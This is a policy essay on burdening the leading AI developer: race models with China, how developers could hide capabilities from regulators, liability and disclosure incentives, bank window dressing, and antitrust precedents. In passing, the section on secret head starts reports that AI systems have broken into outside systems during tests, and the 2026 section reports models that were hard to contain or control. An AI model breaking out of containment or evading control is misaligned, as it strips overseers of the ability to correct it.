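China is the hardest case, because American rules don't bind its developers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures are older and measure test performance rather than time, and a 2% gap on a test can still represent months of work. The paper concludes that leads disappear too quickly to be worth giving up safety for. But that also makes second place more valuable, so developers are more likely to stay behind on purpose.

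Since Chinese developers copy much of their progress from American ones, a slower American frontier would slow them too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around this dependence. In its simplest form, the follower advances each month by a fixed amount *a* from its own research, plus a share δ of the gap *G* between it and the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after:

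ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

A follower can catch up quickly by copying when the gap is wide, but copying helps less as the gap closes, and the follower has to close the rest through its own research. A leader can therefore stop for longer than the length of its lead and still be ahead. Gan takes a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimates. In the simple model, these figures imply that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from copying.

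American developers that each try to stay behind the others would slow down but probably not stop. The next table applies the simple model to that case, with the American lead given in months of American progress at full speed. The last column shows how long China would need to catch up if the Americans then stopped.

| American speed | Lead eventually settles at | Catch-up time after a stop |
|---|---|---|
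| **Full** | 6 months | 12 months |
| **Half** | 2.2 months | 6.8 months |
| **A quarter** | 0.4 months | 1.6 months |
| **Less than a fifth** | China overtakes | – |

The Americans stay ahead as long as their research moves at least as fast as the Chinese developers' own research, which here runs at a fifth of full American speed. But even at half speed, the American lead falls from 6 months to about 3 within a year.

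In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, a leader can stay ahead indefinitely while devoting 0.86% of its computing power to making models more capable, compared with 50% in a full-speed race. If it devotes 0.5% to making models more capable and a quarter to safety, it can lose the lead after about 20 months.

These results depend heavily on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured directly. In Gan's full model, that share starts at 81%. If the true figure were 41%, China would need 7.6 months to catch up instead of 12. A rival with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy would need only 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind.

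Staying ahead also does not guarantee safety. The next table gives Gan's estimates of the worldwide chance of catastrophe, assuming China races at full speed whatever the Americans do.

| What the American developers do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| **Race at full speed** | 80% |
| **Keep their monthly risk below a cap** | 97% |
| **Use only older models for AI research** | 87% |
| **Devote 2.5% of compute to capability research** | 57% |
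| **Devote 5% to capability research and 25% to safety** | 41% |
| **Pause for 12 months and continue safety research** | 29% |

The cap and the older-model rule both reduce the danger from American models but increase the total danger. They slow American developers when models are already very capable, which gives China time to catch up, and two countries then have dangerous frontier models instead of one. The AI Futures Project suggests loosening the cap if China accelerates.

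All these percentages start from an illustrative 75% risk on the American side and assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the takeoff. If both countries paused for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 7% under that assumption, but 79% if each country's danger continued until it completed its own takeoff.

Better protection against copying would give the Americans more time. Halving the rate at which China copies would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months in the full model, while halving the growth of its research capacity would lengthen it only to 13.3. Slower copying would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 18% if the Americans used all the extra time to pause. But if the same measures also stopped American followers from copying the leader, second place would be worth less and fewer developers would choose it.

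The alternative is to bring China under the same restraint. Gan considers a pause of up to 36 months in which each country pays to monitor the other, and asks when the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than a country gains from the agreement. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the time a follower needs to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. That leaves the monitors less time to catch it, so they have to work harder. With his illustrative payoffs, the agreement can hold for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

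## Hiding capabilities from regulators and rivals

Unlike strategic trailing, concealment lets a developer keep the lead while avoiding the burden, as long as nobody finds out. What the developer has to hide depends on which fact about it makes the burden apply.

### Four ways to look less advanced

| What the developer does | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| **Keeps a model internal** | Duties begin when a developer releases a model |
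| **Understates test results** | Duties begin when a model reaches a measured level of capability |
| **Arranges its activity to stay below a line** | Duties begin at a fixed amount of compute or revenue |
| **Does not investigate a risk** | Duties or penalties depend on what the developer knew |

A developer can keep building with a model it hasn't released, so the more it expects to gain from automated research, the less a rule about releases matters to it.

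A developer can understate a model's capabilities by lying about test results, choosing easy tests, or giving the model too little time. Even honest testers seldom find everything a model can do, so a regulator who later measures a higher score can't easily tell whether the first test was dishonest or just poor.

Compute thresholds have a similar problem. Ansari describes research that identifies several ways to reach frontier capability with less training compute than the thresholds specify. A developer might use any of them to save money, so a strong model trained with compute just below a threshold is weak evidence of evasion.

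Not investigating a capability differs from the other three because the developer doesn't know about the capability either. An auditor who reads all the developer's files will find nothing about it, and the developer can't protect anyone from a danger it hasn't found.

A regulator who blocks one way of hiding capabilities may push developers towards another. For example, if duties begin at a measured level of capability instead of at release, a developer has less reason to keep a model internal but more reason to test it badly.

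### A leader that waits for its follower

Developers also hide their progress from each other, which can ruin an agreement to slow down even if no regulator is involved. Fudenberg and Koh show how this can happen in a model of two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total distance it has covered.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety work can handle. It rises at a steady speed *g*, slower than a firm's full speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The risk depends on how far that firm is above the threshold and never falls as the distance grows. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits proportional to exp(α*A* − β*B*). Its own progress raises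 its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

Only the leader's position creates danger, so the follower can move quickly without adding any until it catches up. This makes possible an unusual kind of restraint, in which the follower goes at full speed while a leader not too far above the threshold pauses until either the threshold or the follower reaches it. Once the firms are level, both wait for the threshold to reach them and then advance with it at speed *g*. A leader that starts too far above the threshold keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

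Whether the firms behave this way depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant risk that would make racing exactly as attractive as it is under the actual risks. There are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't keep up a shared slow pace, because either would do better by racing.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

Both are equilibria when the annual risk of disaster is between the two cutoffs. Suppose that a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10%.

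In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the leader expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader at the threshold considers slowing down until its rival catches up. It does so if it expects the rival to slow down too. If it expects the rival to keep racing after catching up, it races at once, because slowing down would be worth about 1.5% less to it.

Faster safety progress, a more dangerous technology and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. A burden on the leader should also help, although Fudenberg and Koh don't include one. If a levy reduced the growth in profits from a year of full-speed work from 20% to 18%, the cutoffs would fall to 4% and 9%, and firms would hold back at lower levels of danger.

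### What a secret head start is worth

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm keeps each new model internal for a fixed time *L* before deploying it, and that its rival learns of the model only at deployment. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for time *L*. When its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps until disaster strikes. With a two-year lag and the numbers above, that lead equals a year of full-speed work.

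The table shows the longest lag at which both firms would still keep to the agreement. It uses Fudenberg and Koh's formula and assumes a discount rate of 30% a year and a risk that is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| **5%** | None |
| **6%** | 0.9 years |
| **7%** | 2.0 years |
| **8%** | 3.5 years |
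| **9%** | 6.1 years |
| **10% or more** | Any |

At a risk of 10% or more, cheating doesn't benefit a firm even if its rival never finds out, because the cheating firm is in danger too. At lower risks, secrecy can break an agreement that both firms would otherwise keep. The lags in the table are too long for AI. If profits, discounting and danger all operated ten times as fast, each lag would be a tenth as long, and two years would become about ten weeks.

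A levy on leading can therefore defeat its own purpose. At a risk of 7%, cutting profit growth to 18% lengthens the tolerable lag from 2.0 to 3.4 years. But if the levy applied only to deployed models, and firms responded by keeping models internal for four years instead of one, an agreement that had worked without the levy would fail.

The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that hidden systems have no effect until the firm deploys them. In practice, AI systems used internally help build their successors, which makes a secret lead more valuable, and several have already broken into outside systems during tests. Visibility is also a limited remedy, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium between the two cutoffs however short the lag is.

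### Choosing not to know

Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating risks, mainly because the findings can be used as evidence against them. If a company's tests reveal a danger, victims can use the results to show that the model can cause that harm and win compensation. They can also use the results to show that the company knew about the danger and seek punitive damages. Customers may leave too, so even without lawsuits a company has some reason not to test for dangers.

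He thinks the problem is worse in AI than elsewhere. Regulators require tests in many dangerous industries, but society relies largely on AI developers to discover what their own models might do. The need for proof can also favour riskier choices. A developer that publishes a model's weights usually can't keep records of how people use it, as it could if it ran the model on its own servers, so victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the published model was responsible.

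Economic theory gives a more favourable picture of liability. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises two 1992 analyses, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* and one by Kaplow and Shavell. Both concluded that strict liability leads people to gather the right amount of information, because someone who must pay for the harm either way can only gain by knowing about it in advance. Kaplow and Shavell found that people may gather too much information under negligence, because those who meet the standard of care pay nothing. Shavell found that the result depends on the details of the negligence rule.

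The disagreement is mostly about proof. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of a flaw that would cause 100 in harm. A test that reveals the flaw costs 5, and a repair costs 20. A developer that always pays for harm expects to spend 15 if it tests and repairs only when necessary, 20 if it repairs without testing, and 50 if it does nothing, so it runs the test. Now suppose that without the developer's own test results, victims would win only one case in five. The developer then expects to pay only 10 if it does nothing, so it prefers not to test.

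In this example, liability encourages testing if victims who lack the company's records still win more than 30% of the time. That win rate may be optimistic for frontier AI. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the experts victims would need as witnesses have worked for the leading companies, own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that when insurance is available, a cautious company may refuse even free information about its risks. An untested company can buy cover at an average price. Testing would help it choose better precautions, but would also reveal whether it is a safe or a dangerous customer, and dangerous customers pay more. A government that required AI developers to buy insurance would therefore be wise to require testing too.

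*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains that a duty to publish results can also discourage testing. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and the values customers place on it are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The product is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each customer 40 in harm. The seller earns 25 per potential customer if everybody knows the product is harmless, 9 if everybody knows it is harmful, and 16 if nobody knows which it is.

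If the seller must publish the result of a test, testing raises its expected profit from 16 to 17. If it may hide a bad result, and most sellers that publish nothing haven't tested, testing raises it to about 20.5. A seller that has to pay 3 for the test will therefore run it only if it can hide a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether customers gain more from the extra good results that are published than they lose from the bad results that are hidden.

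In their model, the choice makes no difference under strict liability, because customers know they will be fully compensated and don't need to worry about the risk. That assurance doesn't extend to an AI catastrophe, because most of the victims would not be customers and the developer might be unable to pay them.

The best counterargument is that lawsuits make companies reveal what they know. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, and studies finding that reputational harm deterred companies more than damages did. He also describes a lawsuit alleging that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release.

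Without the lawsuit, the public might have heard neither account. But litigation can only reveal what someone inside the company has already noticed or written down, so it works against companies that understate their results but does little when a company never ran the test.

### Banks at the end of the year

Banking offers the best measurements of how firms respond when a burden depends on their rank. International rules require extra capital from the banks whose failure would most damage the world's financial system. The BIS, which hosts the committee that writes these rules, publishes the scale. A bank with a score of 130 to 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky assets more heavily. The requirement rises in steps to 3.5% for a score of 530 to 629.

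According to SUERF, a European network for research on money and finance, the score measures each bank's activity relative to that of all the banks, and banks report their figures only as of the end of the business year. A bank that looks smaller on that day may therefore need less capital for much longer.

Suppose a bank with a score of 235 has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. If it reduces its activity by 3% at the end of the year, its score falls to 228 and it needs $5 billion less capital. If enough banks do this to lower total reported activity by 1%, an honest bank's score would rise from 229 to 231 and it would need more capital, although it had changed nothing. The ECB (2023) notes that relative scoring creates such winners and losers and may distort competition.

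Banks do seem to behave like this. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues found in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers the extra capital they need. Banks with more to gain and banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust made larger reductions. Naylor, Corrias and Welz also conclude that banks' efforts to lower these requirements contribute significantly to the year-end pattern. The Basel Committee, which sets the rules, attributes around half of the year-end contractions to such "window dressing", according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

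The other half presumably has different causes, and some people dispute the whole pattern for American banks. The Financial Services Forum, whose members are the largest American banks, examined data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case for systematic window dressing, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Behn and colleagues found that the banks with the most to gain made the largest reductions, which is hard to explain by seasonal effects alone.

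A relative threshold for AI would have the same side effect, since a company that hides a model can leave an honest rival with the leader's duties.

The comparison with banks has limits, because a bank can close a position in December and reopen it in January, but a developer can't temporarily untrain a model. A developer could still schedule a release or an evaluation for just after a reporting date. Regulators can reduce the gain from such timing by using averages over the year or choosing inspection dates at random.

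### What stayed inside in 2026

Axios' November report on internal models also described a debate among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely, and internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

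A company might keep a model internal because it fears the model or because it wants to avoid rules that apply at release, so the gap between internal and public models doesn't show which motive is behind it. But regulation is a weak explanation for today's gap. The duties that begin at release in California and New York are mostly paperwork, which costs far less than months of lost sales, and large developers must report to California on internal use anyway. Avoidance would be a much more plausible motive if Congress required federal approval before each release.

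A developer can also hold a model back without hiding it. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems, but the public knew about it throughout. In June Anthropic launched a less dangerous model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

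METR's work with Anthropic is a harder case. METR had access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

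That reason is plausible, because details of how AI speeds up research at the leading company would help its rivals, which could make the race faster. The redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so a company worried about the race and a self-interested one would have equal reason to make it. Anthropic did not hide the evidence from METR, and METR published the main result, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to want people to read. But the redaction prevented the public from checking METR's reasoning.

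METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Of these cases, this comes closest to understating test results, but the finding doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic did so deliberately. The company was measuring something new, and in November it told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

A change in the rules would provide better evidence about motive. If companies subject to a new approval requirement began waiting longer between finishing a model and releasing it just as the requirement took effect, and other companies did not, the likely reason would be to avoid the requirement.

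### Making concealment less attractive

The simplest remedy for internal-only models is to apply duties to a model as soon as it exists, so that a developer gains nothing by delaying release. But if the duties depend on the results of the developer's own tests, the developer has a reason to test badly or not at all. The regulator should therefore require tests at fixed dates or fixed amounts of compute, whatever results the developer expects, and make only further duties depend on the results.

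Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could fully control what firms investigate, a duty to disclose would no longer discourage them from investigating. In practice, governments have only partial control. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire but not for poisonous smoke. A fixed list of AI tests would leave out dangers its writers hadn't thought of, so outside testers need the freedom to go beyond it.

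Ramakrishnan suggests using damages to encourage investigation. A developer that harmed someone would pay extra if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring them. Ignorance would then hurt a developer instead of helping it, but he doubts that these penalties would be enough without regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) favours using liability and regulation together because regulators lack some of the knowledge that developers have.

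Regulators can encourage self-reporting by reducing the penalty for companies that come forward. The discount often has to be larger than one might expect, because a report can trigger an expensive investigation. Suppose the penalty for an incident is 100, an investigation costs the company 30, and a silent company has a 20% chance of discovery. Silence costs 26 on average (20% of 130). Reporting costs 30 even if the regulator forgives the whole penalty, so the company stays silent. If the regulator instead promised a shorter investigation, costing 10, for companies that report, the company would report as long as the remaining penalty was below 16.

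After the inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI, other developers may have concluded that reporting would hurt them more than staying silent. Regulators could weaken that impression by saying in advance how they will treat companies that come forward. They should still make those companies compensate the victims, or companies could use reporting to avoid responsibility for careless work.

Embedded auditors like those in Amodei's plan would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as an example of an outside evaluator that could play this role. For pacing to work, though, rivals have to learn what the auditor finds, and the evidence might help them catch up. An auditor could avoid this by telling rivals only whether the company has kept to the agreed pace, but they would then have to trust the auditor's judgment, as readers of METR's redacted assessment already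 do.

Trust in an audit depends on the auditor's independence. Many testers have the same ties to the leading companies as the expert witnesses do, and Ramakrishnan adds that former employees of the developers founded many of the leading testing organisations. If auditors had a legal right of access, they would no longer have to stay on good terms with a developer, and barring them from holding shares in the companies they audit would reduce their financial interest.

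Whistleblower protection helps mainly because it makes discovery more likely. In the self-reporting example, if protected employees raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 30%, the company's expected loss from staying silent would be 39. It would then report even if doing so triggered a full investigation, as long as the remaining penalty was below 9. California's law already includes such protection. The open letter about pacing shows that AI employees will speak publicly about danger, although signing a letter their employer endorses takes less courage than reporting that employer to the state.

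Employees can reveal a hidden model or a false test result, but a company that fears such disclosures may restrict the information to a few people, which makes its own safety work harder. Employees also cannot report the result of a test that the company never ran. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful where the law requires the tests, because they can then reveal that the company skipped one.

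## What antitrust of dominant firms shows

Antitrust law has restrained dominant firms for more than a century because a firm without serious rivals can raise prices or keep newcomers out. But if the law punished every firm that got ahead, fewer would try to. That would be a drawback in antitrust, but discouraging developers from trying so hard to win may be the purpose of an AI rule that burdens the leader.

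### The aluminium company that kept growing

In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, a U.S. appeals court had to decide whether the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) had broken the Sherman Act, which makes it illegal to "monopolize" a market. Judge Learned Hand (1945) first had to determine whether Alcoa had a monopoly. It was the only American producer of new aluminium ingot, but its market share could be 33%, 64% or more than 90%, depending on whether the court counted recycled metal and the ingot that Alcoa used in its own factories. Hand thought that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly too little. He chose the highest figure, partly because Alcoa had originally made the metal that others were recycling. A regulator trying to identify the leading AI developer must similarly choose whether to count models that developers use only internally.

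Having a monopoly did not by itself make Alcoa guilty. A firm might have no competitors because the market has room for only one efficient plant, or because it outlasted them through "superior skill, foresight and industry". Hand wrote that the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins".

Alcoa still lost the case. Its output had grown almost eightfold between 1912 and 1934, and nothing had forced it to keep adding capacity before others could enter the market. Hand was willing to assume that the company had done nothing morally wrong after 1912. He held it liable for seizing every opportunity as it came, which is what competitors are supposed to do, so his protection for firms that win by competing is much narrower than it sounds. An AI developer that buys up processors years before it needs them behaves in much the same way.

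Alcoa also pointed out that it had made only about 10% a year on its capital. Hand replied that Congress had not separated good monopolies from bad ones, and that telling them apart would take constant supervision, which courts can't provide. A government that wanted to burden careless AI leaders and spare careful ones would need that kind of supervision.

### Position, conduct and size in Europe

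European law prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position. In its 1983 judgment on the tyre maker Michelin, the European Court of Justice wrote that finding a firm dominant is not in itself a criticism, but that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition, however it became dominant. The case concerned rebates and bonuses on replacement tyres for lorries and buses, which a smaller tyre maker could have offered without breaking this rule.

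The burden comes with dominance, so any rival that became dominant would take it on. The phrase "special responsibility" is vague. *Can we finally say farewell to the 'special responsibility' of dominant companies?* (Allendesalazar, 2008) proposes using it only to describe firms strong enough for their practices to shut out rivals, not as a test of whether a practice is abusive.

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) avoids much of this argument by relying mainly on size. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets three conditions:

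- It had a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company may argue that it is an exception. Otherwise it has six months to comply with duties such as not combining personal data from different services without consent. In 2025 Meta's Marketplace became the first service the European Commission removed from the list of covered services, after it fell below the thresholds.

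A service's size is a poor guide to its capability. On August 31, 2026, the Commission put ChatGPT under the strictest duties of a related law, the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function and submit to independent audits. The Act also covers smaller services, but these duties start at 45 million users, so a developer with the world's most dangerous model and ten million European users would not face them. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission designated Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox on the same day.

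The Digital Markets Act also lets the Commission designate a company that misses the size thresholds but has an entrenched position. In June, the Commission used this power in a preliminary finding against Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, the two largest in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) reports that the decision became final on December 8. AI services could be next, since the Commission promises in its *DMA Review* to assess whether some of them count as virtual assistants, which the Act covers.

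| Rule | Which firms it covers | What a firm must do to break it |
|---|---|---|
| **U.S. ban on monopolizing** | Those with a monopoly (position) | Pursue or defend the monopoly (conduct) |
| **European ban on abuse** | Those with a dominant position (position) | Impair competition (conduct) |
| **Digital Markets Act** | Those above fixed thresholds (size), or with an entrenched gateway (position) | Neglect a listed duty (conduct) |

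None of these rules makes a firm pay merely for being ahead. A levy on the leading AI firm would go further than antitrust law, while requiring that firm to undergo more tests would resemble the Digital Markets Act.

### Gains for the newcomer, losses for the next leader

When the U.S. government sued Microsoft, it argued that the company's practices kept out new firms and so held back innovation. Microsoft replied that firms do research because they hope to become dominant themselves. Segal and Whinston, in *Antitrust in Innovative Industries* (2007), built a model in which both arguments can be right:

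1. In each period one firm leads and another tries to overtake it. The challenger's spending on research determines its chance of success, *p*.
2. If the research fails, the leader earns *M*.
3. If it succeeds, the new leader earns *N* in its first period, and the old leader earns *O*.
4. In the next period the new leader faces a challenger of its own.

If a unit of profit due next period is worth *v* today, the expected profit over an innovation's lifetime is:

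*N* + *v*[(1 − *p*)*M* + *pO*] / [1 − *v*(1 − *p*)]

A policy speeds up research if it raises this sum at the current level of *p*. Protecting newcomers raises *N*, but the same policy will later protect others against today's newcomer, so *O* or *M* may fall.

If *v* is 0.9 and *p* is 20%, the sum is about *N* + 2.57*M* + 0.64*O*. The table applies this sum to three invented rules.

| Rule | Change in *N* | Change in *O* | Change in *M* | Change in lifetime profit |
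|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old leader must give a successful challenger access to its customers** | +10 | −10 | 0 | +3.6 |
| **The same, but the old leader loses twice as much** | +10 | −20 | 0 | −2.9 |
| **Established leader pays a charge every period** | 0 | −5 | −5 | −16.1 |

The first rule speeds up research even though each firm gains and later loses the same amount, because the gain comes first. In general, if the rule doesn't affect *M*, protecting newcomers speeds up research as long as it doesn't reduce the two firms' combined profit in the period of entry. The regular charge is the better choice for someone who wants slower research. It applies to whoever leads and gives challengers nothing, and it slows research for much the same reason that a smaller prize slows a patent race.

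Fast growth changes the result. If profits double after the first period and then level off, the newcomer's early gain under the first rule is worth only 5, and lifetime profit falls by 1.4. Protecting newcomers may therefore speed up a booming AI market less than a mature one, or even slow it.

Limiting the long contracts that a leader uses to discourage rivals involves no such trade-off. Suppose the leader's product is worth 100 more to each customer than the next best, and a challenger has a 20% chance of overtaking it. A customer without a contract is then worth 80 to the leader on average. The most a customer will pay extra to sign in advance is also 80, so the leader gains nothing directly from the contract. But each contract leaves the challenger with one fewer potential customer, so it does less research. Legal limits on such contracts therefore speed up research without making it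 less valuable to be the next leader. An antitrust authority that freed a leading AI company's customers in this way would probably benefit those customers and speed up the race.

In this basic model only challengers do research, which is not true of AI. Segal and Whinston also study versions in which the leader does research, and they find many circumstances in which protecting newcomers increases research by both firms.

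### What happened when Bell gave away its patents

In 1949 the U.S. government sued the Bell System, which provided most of the country's telephone service, for monopolizing telephone equipment. The settlement of January 1956 left the company intact but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge. These made up 1.3% of all American patents in force and included patents on the transistor. The settlement also barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications.

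*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. It compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents by others that matched them in publication year, technology class and number of early citations. The two groups attracted similar numbers of citations until 1954, when Bell offered to license its patents. Bell's patents then attracted more citations than the others until about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

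The increase over five years was 17%, or about 1,000 citations. It was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. Companies that already had free access to Bell's patents did not start citing them more, which makes it more likely that the licences caused the increase. Bell built on its own patents less than before, but the drop was too small to cancel the increase. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started".

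The increase did not occur in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. About 42% of Bell's patents belonged to that field, but Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could use the technology but had almost no customers. The published version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) again finds a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications.

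A burden on the leader can therefore speed up everyone else. The contest between two developers also predicts this when the follower receives the leader's advantage. AI followers can sell over the internet without the leader's permission, so an order to share a frontier model would probably have the same effect as the Bell licences had outside telecommunications. The order might achieve less if the leader also controlled the cloud services that its rivals needed.

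The study offers little evidence about a rule that applies to every future leader. The burden applied specifically to Bell, and the free licences covered only inventions it had already made. A start-up that built on the transistor had no reason to think it would have to license its own patents for free if it succeeded. Watzinger and colleagues therefore observed the benefit to followers with almost none of the discouragement that a permanent duty to share would cause. They also counted patent citations, which are a rough measure of how fast a technology advances.

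### Do the rules protect the leader?

A common objection to AI regulation is that it ends up protecting the companies it targets. An audit costs roughly the same whether a company is large or small, so it burdens the largest company least. Karpf and Khan both raised versions of this objection in the 2026 debate, Karpf in a complaint about Anthropic's plan and Khan in a comparison of audits to a tollbooth.

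The usual reply to this objection is that small companies are exempt, but that protects only companies below the threshold. California and New York reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose those duties cost each covered company $20 million a year. A leader with $40 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of it, a follower with $600 million would pay 3.3%, and a start-up with $400 million would pay nothing. Relative to revenue, the follower's burden would be 67 times the leader's, though the follower may be the company most likely to challenge the leader next.

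The two state laws are too new for their costs to show up in market shares. Stern's study of medical devices is better evidence. It supports part of the objection, since firms short of money were less likely to be pioneers. But pioneers also waited longest for approval, so regulation can burden small firms and leaders at the same time. Neither result shows how much an AI audit would matter to a company that can already afford to train a frontier model, and it may matter very little.

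Rules that apply only to the leader work differently, because exempt rivals have no compliance costs to spread. The Commission's review of the Digital Markets Act reports that smaller browsers and search engines gained users after gatekeepers had to offer people a choice, and that about 40 outside developers now use gatekeepers' data transfer systems. The Commission was reviewing its own law, and some people complained to it that gatekeepers were sidestepping their duties. Still, the cost of a duty that only the largest firms have seems unlikely to shut out small ones.

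But a role-based burden can protect the leader in another way. Suppose the leader's duties require $100 million of new security and testing facilities, which the present leader has already paid for. A follower that would gain $80 million by overtaking it will now stay behind, because it expects to inherit the burden. This slows the race, but it also makes the leader's position safer. People who want a slower race have to accept some of this protection for the leader, unless the government helps followers pay for the facilities.

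### Where more innovation is not the goal

Antitrust law aims to lower prices and increase innovation. Hand reported a common belief that rivalry stimulates industry and that a lack of competition is "a narcotic". A monopolist that innovates slowly is bad for buyers of aluminium. But if the danger from AI comes from models improving faster than people can make them safe, a leader that innovates slowly may be better, and a 17% rise in follow-on inventions could be a reason to reject the rule that produced it.

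The reversal is only partial, because some innovation makes AI safer. A government could require the leader to share methods for testing or controlling models, but not the models themselves. The Bell study suggests that start-ups in particular would build on these methods, though some of the methods would also make it easier to develop more capable models.

Hand wrote that Congress had wanted to end great concentrations of capital partly "because of the helplessness of the individual before them", a reason unrelated to prices. If a burden on whichever company leads slows the race by discouraging challengers, it may leave one company in control of the most powerful AI for longer. A calculation that counts only the chance of an accident leaves out that harm.

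Antitrust is also slow. The government sued Alcoa in April 1937, and Hand decided the case in March 1945, after a trial with more than 40,000 pages of testimony. The Bell case took seven years. The Digital Markets Act is much quicker for companies that meet its size thresholds, which the Commission has 45 working days to designate. When the Commission had to judge companies' positions in the cloud market, it took almost 13 months, and the companies then had six more months to comply. That delay was tolerable because the two firms had led the market for nearly two decades. In AI, where leads are much shorter, a company that led when the investigation began might be third by the time its duties took effect.

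### Agreements to slow down

If AI companies instead agreed to slow down, antitrust law could prohibit the agreement. Hand wrote that some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up territory, are illegal "no matter how beneficent they may be". Courts have weighed the merits of some other restrictions since 1911, so a court might uphold an agreement to limit training compute. But the agreement would restrict competition between the largest companies on product quality, and they couldn't be sure in advance that a court would consider the safety benefits.

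Enforcing the agreement would be riskier still. Hand described a group of dressmakers who boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The dressmakers offered to prove that the boycott helped workers, shops and customers as well as themselves. The Federal Trade Commission refused to hear the evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. AI developers that jointly refused to deal with a company that wouldn't slow down could expect similar treatment, even if their fears were justified.

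European law raises the same problem. The Digital Markets Act leaves the ordinary bans on anti-competitive agreements in force, so designating a developer as a gatekeeper would not permit it to coordinate with its rivals.

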